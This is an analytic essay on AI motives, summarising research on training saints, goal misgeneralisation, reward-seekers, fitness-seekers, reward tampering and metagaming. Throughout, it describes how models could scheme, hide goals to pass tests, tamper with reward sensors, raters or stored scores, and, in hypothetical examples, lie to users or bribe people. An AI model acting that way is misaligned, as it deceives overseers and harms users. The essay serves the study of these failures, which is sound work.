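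Carlsmith includes saints with a badly specified goal among the models that could be dangerous and seek power. But he finds models that do not play the training game less worrying than schemers, provided their goals stay within the episode. Such a model pursues its goal openly, even when it predicts that doing so will get negative reward. Developers can therefore look for a wrong goal by giving the model a chance to act on it. With a saint, they need a different grader from the one used in training, because the training grader rewards what the saint does. For a coding model, tests it has never seen might be enough.

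Carlsmith also argues that a model's goals need only lead to acceptable behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive, given the options it will have, and not to good results under unlimited optimisation. A training saint with a slightly wrong goal could meet that standard for years and then fail when someone gives it a new tool.

### Do saints reward hack?

Carlsmith separates saints from reward-seekers partly on the grounds that reward-seekers will "reward hack" and saints will not, but this is false on most current definitions of reward hacking.

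*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance by the true one. It calls an imperfect reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Unit tests fail this condition because a table of memorised answers scores 1, while a program that handles most inputs but fails one test scores 0 and is more useful to the user. This definition doesn't mention motive. Neither does one of the senses in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, which depends on the combination of the model, the reward it was trained on and the true reward. A 2025 post on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic defines reward hacking as getting high reward despite violating the intent of a request. A saint that hard-codes its answers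 is reward hacking under all three definitions.

Højmark and colleagues mention an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. They do not count this as reward-seeking because the agent had no situational awareness, though they add that such awareness comes in degrees. If the agent had a goal at all, it was probably something like hitting targets, which is what the game's score rewarded.

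Carlsmith's claim holds for a narrower category, tampering with the reward process. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement itself, as a special kind of reward hacking. It argues that wireheading calls for a change in the system's architecture, whereas ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification. Gao similarly describes specification gaming as caring about the world in the wrong way, and the various kinds of tampering as not caring about the world. A saint can game a specification, but only a model that cares about some part of the reward process would tamper for the sake of the score.

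Hard-coding can fall on either side of that line, depending on which row of the table one accepts. If it counts as tampering, Carlsmith's claim holds for coding models too, but only because a "saint" is then defined as a model that wants correct code. A developer who catches a model hard-coding therefore cannot yet tell whether it is a saint with a badly specified goal or a reward-seeker. The developer would learn more from what the model does when the tests no longer determine its reward. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker to put its effort elsewhere once some cue convinces it that this is the case. A saint that values passing tests would keep trying to pass them.

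## Misgeneralised models that do not play the training game

Like a saint, a misgeneralised model does not aim at reward, so it would carry on as before if the tests stopped determining its reward. The difference is that it would be pursuing a proxy goal.

A model can have a proxy goal without belonging to this class. Researchers call learning such a goal "goal misgeneralisation", but they often use the term for other classes too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply it to a deceptive model that behaves well only because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. That model is a schemer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation, and a model that tampers because it values reward is a reward-seeker. Neither model belongs in this class, because both aim at the reward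 process.

Shah and colleagues also use "goal" loosely. On their definition, a model has a goal in some setting if one can view its behaviour there as carrying out a task, even if the model has no inner representation of the task and no desire to carry it out, whereas Carlsmith has in mind models that plan. Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation meet only the looser standard, so they show that training on a correct reward can produce skilled behaviour directed at something else, but not that a planning AI would end up with such a goal.

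### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. Nothing else earned points, so the reward was correct. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

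An agent that ignores coins will still run into some, so its score means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than that baseline implies, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found nearly the same score whether the coin was visible or not. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

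The training levels did not separate the goal of running right from the goal of running to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to improve the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two components had learned different proxies for getting the coin.

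Modest changes to training largely fixed the problem in this game. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ignored the coin much less often. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% later collected coins anywhere. A maze required a larger change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and then, in further training runs, widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

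How much variety is enough depends partly on how much lost reward the training method tolerates. Suppose that each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and that an agent with a proxy goal does as well as possible except in one level out of 10,000. Its average reward is then at most 0.0001 below the best possible, and a method that tolerates a loss that small may never correct the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for methods that approximately maximise average reward. It also proves that minimising the agent's worst expected shortfall instead is robust to the problem. This approach makes a rare situation count as much as a common one.

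Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of proxy too. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. This is an error only if the developers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent behaved as though collecting them were the goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because they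 came up more often than the reward.

### Skill in pursuit of the wrong thing

A model can also fail in a new situation because its skills don't carry over. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

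When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it could no longer navigate competently and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent navigated as skilfully as ever but followed the bot from penalty to penalty, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Nobody had designed the agent to fail this way; it came from an earlier project on learning by imitation.

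Shah and colleagues therefore require that the model still be *able* to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would get it to do so. Langosco and colleagues use a statistical criterion instead. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. They compare two explanations of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

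The first probability is that of the record if the system was pursuing an objective, averaged over possible objectives *R*. The second averages instead over "devices" *d*, which are fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any objective. η is the prior weight of each objective or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low and, on average, the first probability is higher than the second.

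Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with an objective had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, it gave about 0.07. Paths to the true goal also scored 0.9999, so the calculation can detect a goal, but only by checking the reward can one tell whether it is the right goal. They concede that the method soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that η is hard to choose well.

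The distinction between the two failures affects how developers should respond. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is valuable. Improving the world model would probably reduce failures of competence. But if the model of what is valuable is biased, the same improvement could make the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

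A model can also learn a goal that is only partly right. In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents gain a point for collecting an apple and lose one for colliding with a monster. A shield destroys a monster on contact but earns nothing. Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, creating a situation they had rarely encountered in training, and then kept collecting useless shields instead of focusing on apples. They did shift towards apples somewhat, but less than agents trained on longer episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had already encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes.

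### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues also produced goal misgeneralisation in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues about sums with exactly two unknown variables. In each dialogue, a computer asked for the two values and then gave the answer. Gopher also did well with one or three unknowns. But when a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before answering, even though its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. Ten examples in a prompt were enough to create the kind of ambiguity that can arise from a long training run, without changing the model's weights.

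Other failures are harder to classify. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer. If so, the model learned what the raters rewarded, and the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues left the question open. The same doubt arises whenever nobody knows how the grader would have scored a case that was not in training.

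A more recent experiment resembles Keys and Chests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent moved through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the key still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The result extends the earlier finding to an agent given its task in written instructions, but it does not show where the attraction to the key came from. The model may have learned it from text about games in which keys are worth having, and that process would differ from the one that produced the key-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues.

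*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) brings the theory closer to models that have beliefs. It studies agents that act on their own picture of the world, such as one trained to predict whether code is correct. It uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where different goals do equally well in training, and proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. Like Shah and colleagues, it excludes agents that have lost their capabilities. The theorem gives no estimate of how often misgeneralisation happens.

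Shah and colleagues asked for estimates of this kind because they deliberately designed many of their examples to fail. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a similar question, whether one can predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue in new environments. The study covers more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. But these are small reinforcement-learning agents, and the cases from language models are still too few and too varied to support predictions.

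### Habits that earn reward

Many of the unwanted behaviours that language models learn are more like tricks than goals. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. If the grader does not count skipped tests as failures, training will reinforce this. The model can then skip any test that looks difficult without ever thinking about a grader, which is reward hacking without reward-seeking.

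A reward can also create a habit that spreads beyond the setting where developers applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for such metaphors when training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. The models had learned what the reward favoured in the Nerdy personality and generalised it in a way nobody intended, but they need not have been trying to achieve anything by mentioning goblins.

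It is harder to tell whether a model that cheats on tests does so out of habit. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of this behaviour by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. This difference could come from learned tricks, since the models had trained largely on coding and mathematics, or from a general style of reasoning that is more useful for cheating in code. Without access to the training runs, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

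They also varied how much the models reasoned before acting, since more reasoning might lead a model to reconsider if it cheated out of habit, but might help it cheat if it did so deliberately. All six models they compared cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, although for three the difference was within the margin of error. But two Claude models from 2025 cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all. Both habit and deliberation may therefore have contributed to the cheating.

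Another way to detect deliberation is to vary the penalty for acting honestly. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, agents play noughts and crosses or chess against a computer opponent, and can cheat or take a legitimate hint that loses them points. The most capable models cheated steadily more often as the penalty rose, while less capable ones such as GPT-OSS showed no such smooth response. A fixed habit would not track the penalty this way, so the capable models seem to have been weighing their options. This does not make them reward-seekers, because the task itself was to maximise points, and a model that simply wanted to follow its instructions would have weighed the options in the same way.

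A single trick hardly counts as a goal, but a model may have dozens, such as skipping slow tests, loosening comparisons that fail and suppressing error messages. In familiar code, these habits together look just like a goal of avoiding failed tests. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits *some* objective, so calling the habits a goal is useful only if it helps to predict what the model will do next.

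Developers can test whether a model has a goal or only a habit by blocking its usual method. Suppose they disable the skip marker and tell the model that they have done so. A model with only the habit will add the marker anyway or fail the test. A model whose goal is to avoid failed tests will look for another way, perhaps one it never used in training, such as deleting the test file. It will also drop a trick that does more harm than good to that goal. A set of habits counts as a goal to the extent that a single aim explains which methods the model chooses when circumstances change. The agent in Monster Gridworld would count only partly, because it pursued shields somewhat less once the monsters had gone.

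Carlsmith's scheme does not cover a model that has only habits. If the model instead wants to avoid failed tests as an end in itself, and does not care about the rest of the grading, it may be a misgeneralised model or a saint, depending on whether one takes the specified goal to be correct code or code that passes the tests.

### Awareness and the reach of the goal

Carlsmith divides models that do not play the training game into three groups based on what they know about their situation and how far into the future their goals extend.

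The first group lacks the situational awareness needed to play the training game. The CoinRun agent belongs to this group, if it has a goal at all. It cannot hide its goal from a training process it knows nothing about, so moving the coin is enough to reveal it. Carlsmith worries comparatively little about such models, because a model that knows so little about the world is bad at gaining power or deceiving people.

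This reassurance is weaker for a model that knows a lot about the world but little about its own place in it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, and that came to value restaurant bookings. During the pandemic, the user asks for a video call. The assistant presses her to eat out and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. To do this, it has to understand her worries, but not that it was ever in training. People could infer its goal from its bookings, but she might be ill by then. Carlsmith, however, expects sufficiently advanced models to become situationally aware at some point in training.

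Models in the second group are aware, but their goals end with the episode. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to help with scientific research, and it learns to follow its curiosity within the episode, even when this is harmful or dishonest. Like a saint whose goal stays within the episode, it acts on its goal openly even when it expects a negative reward, and it does not mind if training then gives its successors different goals. It is therefore easy to construct an honest test, meaning a truthful offer under which the model's best option is to reveal its real goal.

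The danger grows with the length of the episode. Suppose a month-long research project counts as one episode, and people can shut the model down at weekly reviews. A model that wants to satisfy its curiosity during that month has a reason to look harmless at the early reviews and wait until it has access to the laboratory. Carlsmith notes that in long episodes this kind of planning can closely resemble scheming. Correcting the model is also risky, because the update that follows bad behaviour might produce a schemer or a reward-seeker.

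A model in the third group is aware and has goals that extend beyond the episode, but does not play the training game. It might want to pursue its curiosity over all time. Researchers often assume that such a model would become a schemer, because indulging its curiosity now would lead people to shut it down or change its goal. Carlsmith is not sure, because gaming training may be a poor way to achieve the goal, for example if the model does not expect the goal to survive training anyway. If the model has no plan to hide, it will probably follow its curiosity as openly as a model in the second group.

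Developers can rely on this openness least in the third group, since the model would have a motive to hide if it changed its mind about what works. Carlsmith also describes an intermediate case, in which a model might follow its curiosity through most of training, earn good enough reward that way, and pretend to be harmless only when people ask about or test its goals. It would not be optimising for reward in general, but he treats it as a schemer for most purposes because it would defeat the same tests.

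Even a model that hides nothing in training may become dangerous later, when it meets very unfamiliar circumstances, gains new options or reflects on its goals. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding assistant that wants people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code into a project. At first it gets the most clicks by writing useful code. Later, after learning from the internet what it is and who monitors it, it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. They thought this exact scenario unlikely but knew of no technical reason to rule it out.

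In all three groups, as with the gold cupcakes, developers still have to think of the right test. Carlsmith adds that testing in enough different circumstances may be difficult and expensive.

### The comparison with evolution

Evolution selects for reproductive success, but people pursue food, love, pleasure and status, and many use contraception. Langosco and colleagues give this as an example of a general pattern, in which a demanding goal has many proxies and sub-goals, some of which are simpler to pursue or give more frequent feedback. They cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who observed that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true objective if it learns from a proxy reward.

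The comparison with human evolution shows that a process which selects for one outcome can produce capable agents that care about other things, and that they can keep caring about those things after they learn what the process selects for. Carlsmith points out that people with long-term goals understand natural selection but rarely try to maximise their reproductive fitness as a means to those goals. They resemble the third group of models, which are aware and have long-term goals but do not play the training game, so human evolution is an example of misgeneralisation without scheming.

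The example of human evolution is weak evidence of how often training neural networks will have the same result. Evolution changes genomes, and the brains that genomes build then learn for decades, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Evolution is also slow. Modern contraception has existed for only a few generations, so selection has had little time to change how people respond to it, while developers can add an unfamiliar situation to training and correct the model within hours.

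People also risk less than models do by ignoring the process that shaped them. Someone who has no children keeps their own values for the rest of their life, but if a model ignores reward during training, the next update may change its goal. A model that cares about the future therefore has a reason, which people lack, to play the training game.

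## Reward-seekers: what exactly they value

A reward-seeker plays the training game because it values doing well by some part of the reward process for its own sake, and only for the current episode. A model that plays the game to protect its goal wants reward only as a means. Carlsmith assumes that a reward-seeker also understands its situation, so he leaves out models that don't, such as his silly example of a model that values something like reward but believes that it is a giraffe.

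### Reward now and reward for all time

A model that wants as much reward as possible over all time behaves differently from a reward-seeker, which values only reward in the current episode. Suppose a model can earn 10 points in this episode by openly cheating, after which its developers will replace it. If it behaves well, it earns 3 points now and 3 in each of the next 50 episodes. A reward-seeker would take the 10 points, while a model that wants reward over all time would prefer the total of 153. The second model therefore has a reason to hide what it wants, to care about which model its developers keep, and perhaps to scheme for control over the source of its reward.

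Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about reward after the episode. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* gives the example of training that runs from 1 January to 1 July. This training cannot penalise a model for ignoring what happens in August, so none of its episodes lasts longer than six months. Episodes may be far shorter than that, but they may also be longer than developers suppose. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with updates along the way, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. That final choice puts some pressure on agents to sacrifice reward in earlier games for a better result in the last one, even if the developers call each game an episode.

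Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not match a single transcript. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the check separately, the work and the check belong to different episodes. A reward-seeker doing the check therefore loses no reward by reporting that it cheated a moment earlier. Work from many transcripts can also belong to one episode if it all contributes to the same reward.

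### Sensor, verdict or stored number

"Reward" can mean any part of the reward process. Suppose a human rater scores the pictures from the camera above the coin tray, and a computer stores the scores. A reward-seeker might value the picture, the rater's verdict or the stored score, and it would act differently depending on which one it valued.

| Opportunity | Values the picture | Values the verdict | Values the stored number |
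|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a photograph of a full tray under the lens | Takes it | Takes it if the rater will be fooled | Takes it if the rater will be fooled |
| Talk the rater into giving a half-empty tray full marks | Has no reason to | Takes it | Takes it |
| Change the score in the database | Has no reason to | Has no reason to | Takes it |

A model that values a late link in the chain has a reason to manipulate every earlier link, because each one influences the link it values. A model that values the picture has no such reason to manipulate the rater or the database. The models also behave differently when a link breaks. If the computer stores a zero whatever the rater decides, a model that values the rater's verdict will keep trying to please the rater, while a model that values the stored number will look for a way into the database.

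Even "the stored score" is ambiguous, since a log may hold one copy and the training algorithm another. Redwood Research considers a model that values the copy used by gradient descent. If this model found a bug that let it overwrite that copy, it would do so even if its code failed the tests and the log recorded a low score.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes the trick with the photograph as tampering with the reward function's input, because the agent gives the function the input it would receive if the world were as the designers wished. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this with tampering with the function itself. It notes that developers can test a reward function on any input they like, but it is much harder to put the world into any state they like and see what the sensors report. This makes it harder to discover in advance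 how a model could fool the sensors.

### Which reward, and whose

Carlsmith draws three further distinctions, all of which he considers hazy.

If developers score only some episodes, a model could value either actual reward, which it gets only when an episode is scored, or conditional reward, which is what it would get if the episode were scored. Suppose developers score a tenth of a chatbot's conversations, plus every conversation in which the user presses a feedback button. A plain, helpful answer would score 10, and an answer that pesters the user into pressing the button would score 8. A model that values actual reward expects 1 point from the plain answer and 8 from pestering, so it pesters. A model that values conditional reward compares 10 with 8 and gives the plain answer. Carlsmith thinks training may work against valuing actual reward, because a model that values it sometimes accepts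 a lower score to get its episode scored. In the example, pestering earns less than the plain answer would in every scored conversation.

The reward process can also change. Suppose raters preferred long answers in 2023 and short ones in 2024. A model that values doing well by the 2023 process would keep writing long answers, while one that values doing well by whichever process is current would switch to short ones. The second model also has a reason to predict the next change and perhaps to influence it. Carlsmith considers attachment to a fixed process less likely because any training in 2024 would push against it, though this argument applies only while training continues.

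Lastly, a model could care about a physical process or a hypothetical one, such as the opinion of an imaginary panel of expert reviewers. A model that values a real panel's verdict could bribe the panel. It is much less clear what a model would do to win the approval of an imaginary panel, although Carlsmith worries that wanting this approval might still give it a reason to seek power.

Reward-seekers are also harder to distinguish from training saints if the reward process they value is hypothetical. Suppose a model wants to produce answers that the 2023 raters would have rewarded if nobody had deceived or pressured them. This is very nearly the specified goal, and the model would gain nothing from a hacked database. Reward-seekers' distinctive behaviour therefore comes mostly from valuing a process that exists and that the model could interfere with.

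### Fitness-seekers and the return on an action

Redwood Research argues that whatever makes reward-seeking plausible also makes several similar motives plausible. In the causal chain it describes, an action earns reward, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action, and that reinforcement helps determine which motives influence the model's behaviour after deployment. Fitness-seekers value that final influence or something shortly before it in the chain. Schemers value something that the influence would let them achieve. A habit of hard-coding answers earns reward but comes too early in the chain to count as fitness-seeking.

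One member of the family values the return on its current action. The update formula given earlier credits every action with the reward of the whole episode, but many algorithms credit an action only with the rewards that follow it. Their discounted sum is the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is the sum Cotra used for Alex, except that the reward following the action at step *t* is labelled *r_t* instead of *r_{t+1}*.

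An invented episode with two actions and γ = 1 shows how this value differs from valuing the whole episode's reward. The model first writes a program that contains an error. It can then either fix the error or write the documentation. At the end, the grader scores the program and the documentation separately, and the algorithm credits the program's score to the first action and the documentation's score to the second.

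| Second action | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Sum for the episode | Return on the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the error | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Write the documentation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A model that values the episode's total reward fixes the error, while one that values the return on its current action writes the documentation, because the program's score is the reward for an action it has already taken. Changing γ would not make the second model fix the error, since *G*₂ excludes *r*₁.

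The example treats "reward on the episode" as a plain sum, although Redwood Research uses that phrase only for a single reward at the end and considers it ill-defined when there are several. Valuing the plain sum differs from valuing the return when the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 2.5 now, so a model that values its return prefers an immediate 4, while a model that values the plain sum waits for the 10. This difference comes from how the rewards are added up. It doesn't put the actions in conflict, because under this kind of discounting a model that values its return would also have preferred the 4 when it chose the previous action. In the programming example the actions do conflict, since the first would benefit if the second fixed the error.

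Now suppose that the only reward is a score *R* at the final step *T*. The formula reduces to

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

If an episode's only reward, *R*, comes at the end and γ = 1, every action's return equals *R*. If γ is smaller and the episode's length is fixed, the return is *R* multiplied by a number the model cannot change, so the same action is still best. If the model could end the episode early, discounting would give it a reason to do so. A single final reward is standard in reinforcement learning for language models, according to Redwood Research, so ordinary training would not distinguish the two motives.

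Reward-seekers may still differ in how dangerous they are, depending on what exactly they value. Taking over the world with one action would be nearly impossible, so a model that cares only about its current action would have to cooperate with itself across many. If an early action helps the model seize control of the reward later, the model then has no selfish reason to reward that early action. Redwood Research takes only limited comfort from this, because the model would give up almost nothing by rewarding the early action at that point, so even a slight regard for it would be enough.

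Developers might create return-on-the-action seekers on purpose by adding a separate approval score to the return on each action during training. They could later set this score to zero, and the model's actions would again work together towards the final reward. Redwood Research warns that this method could just as easily produce a jumble of other motives. It also finds the motive somewhat less plausible if an "action" is a single token, the fragment of text a language model produces at each step, because the model would have so little computation in which to pursue it.

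An appendix describes some stranger models related to reward-seekers. One values having a high reward relative to other attempts at the same task. Some training algorithms reinforce attempts that beat their group's average. If two attempts earn 8 each, neither is reinforced. If one could cut the other's reward to 2, the average would fall to 5 and it would finish 3 above it. Another model sincerely sees itself as a helpful assistant, but training has convinced it that users want whatever earns reward. It acts much like a reward-seeker, though evidence about what a user really wants might change its behaviour.

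### The model that wants to be deployed

A deployment influence-seeker, as Redwood Research calls it, wants as an end in itself to be the model doing the work once the company has chosen one. It seeks reward only when that helps it to be chosen. If developers truthfully offer a high reward for some harmful act, a reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows that they will then try to remove the tendency. The influence-seeker declines because accepting would keep it from being chosen.

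Quirks in training can make a desire for the model's own way of acting to persist a better fit than a desire for reward. Many algorithms limit how far a single update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 5 and another gives a 1% chance of 1,000. A model that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, which is worth 10 on average. But if 5 and 1,000 are both large enough to reach the limit, winning the gamble strengthens the model's behaviour no more than the certain 5 does, and it happens only 1% of the time. A model that wants its own way of acting to persist would therefore take the 5. So would a model that values reward but cares little about amounts beyond a certain size, and Redwood Research considers it quite plausible that training would produce such a model too.

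The influence-seeker fits awkwardly into Carlsmith's scheme. It is not a reward-seeker, because it wants reward as a means to something that happens after the episode. It is a schemer if having its behaviour used across a company counts as power. But if it only wants to keep reviewing code, "schemer" seems too strong, and its motive is one of the instrumental motives unrelated to power that Carlsmith left uncategorised.

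Redwood Research separates the central cases by how far ahead they look. An influence-seeker cares about the present round of selection or the coming deployment, whereas a schemer may care about decades. An influence-seeker could become more like a schemer in several ways. Once the company has deployed it and no longer trains it, the model has most of what it wanted, so a small interest in longer-term influence could come to guide its decisions. Reflection might have the same effect, because short-sighted goals give a model little reason to preserve them. Total power would also secure a model's position permanently, which gives even a fairly short-sighted influence-seeker a reason to take such power if it can. A schemer could also become an influence-seeker. If it performs well throughout training, it doesn't need to keep remembering why it wanted to be selected, and training might remove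 that reason while leaving the desire to be selected.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Experimenters have mostly needed a definition they can apply without knowing a model's ultimate motive. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in deployment. The definition applies to a model on a particular kind of input, because a model might rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users in ordinary chat but think explicitly about graders when a task resembles its training.

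| Model | Carlsmith | Redwood Research | Højmark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values this episode's reward for its own sake | reward-seeker | fitness-seeker | reward-seeking |
| Wants to be deployed and pleases graders to that end | schemer, if deployment counts as power | fitness-seeker | reward-seeking |
| Pleases graders now to gain power for an unrelated goal | schemer | schemer | reward-seeking |
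| Believes that users want whatever earns reward | no clear class | fitness-seeker | reward-seeking, if it attends to the grader |
| Skips difficult tests out of habit | not a reward-seeker | not a fitness-seeker | not reward-seeking |

The broad definition suits measurement because a model that values approval and a model that only needs it for some other goal can respond in the same way to news about the grader. This also means that a positive result does not show that a model belongs to Carlsmith's class. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post, acknowledges that all the researchers' results fit both possibilities. The researchers still think that current reward-seeking is probably terminal, and that there is a continuous range between the terminal and instrumental forms. They propose distinguishing the two by changing what a model believes about the grader's power.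 A schemer should lose interest in a grader that can no longer affect its long-term goal, while a terminal reward-seeker should keep trying to please it.

### Hacking, metagaming and awareness of a test

Reward-seeking is a motive, but a model can also hack its reward out of habit, as with the coding model that skips difficult tests. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such behaviours as reflexes instilled by reward and distinguishes them from the flexible pursuit of reward. Its author reports that it is easy to get Anthropic's model Claude Opus to understand that users dislike its habit of making work look successful, but hardly ever possible to get it to act on this. If the model were trying to satisfy users, or even to fool them into being satisfied, knowing this should change its behaviour. The evidence is personal experience, and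 another researcher objected that models do adapt to what they think graders want. The author agreed that this happens in some settings.

"Metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's action using something only the player knows. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a paper from OpenAI researchers, defines it as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". For example, a model is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, when nothing in the task mentions such tests. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the tests or doesn't decide whether it is being trained, evaluated or used.

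Awareness of being tested is narrower than metagaming. For alignment tests, OpenAI's researchers ask whether a model behaves better *because* it knows it is being tested. They followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 voiced this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. On difficult engineering tests the share stayed at zero, but metagaming still increased. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments even as metagaming increased.

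Each of the four can occur alone:

- **Reward hacking:** the coding model skips difficult tests out of habit.
- **Reward-seeking:** a model's instructions state that raters score its conversations for politeness and that the scores will train it. It is polite for the sake of the score. It has used no loophole, has looked no further than its instructions, and believes that it is in training and not in a test.
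- **Metagaming:** a model wonders whether a monitor records its actions, and then does what the user asked because it wants to help. As Højmark and colleagues note, a metagaming model might ignore the grader's preferences or even act against them.
- **Awareness of being tested:** a model reads in its instructions that it is taking a test, and answers the questions as it would anywhere else.

In the last case the model has to learn about the test from its instructions. If it worked this out for itself, its reasoning would normally count as metagaming. The OpenAI researchers compared the two labels across five alignment tests and found that essentially every case in which the model voiced awareness of the test also counted as metagaming. The few exceptions looked like labelling errors.

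Whether a model is metagaming depends on what belongs to the scenario's "narrative", and the LessWrong post questions whether that phrase means anything. It argues that a language model receives text and has to work out what produced it. The text doesn't mark what story the researcher had in mind, so the model can't be expected to stay inside that story. One of the metagaming researchers replied that the definition could be better but that many cases are clear, such as a model that worries about a monitor nobody has mentioned.

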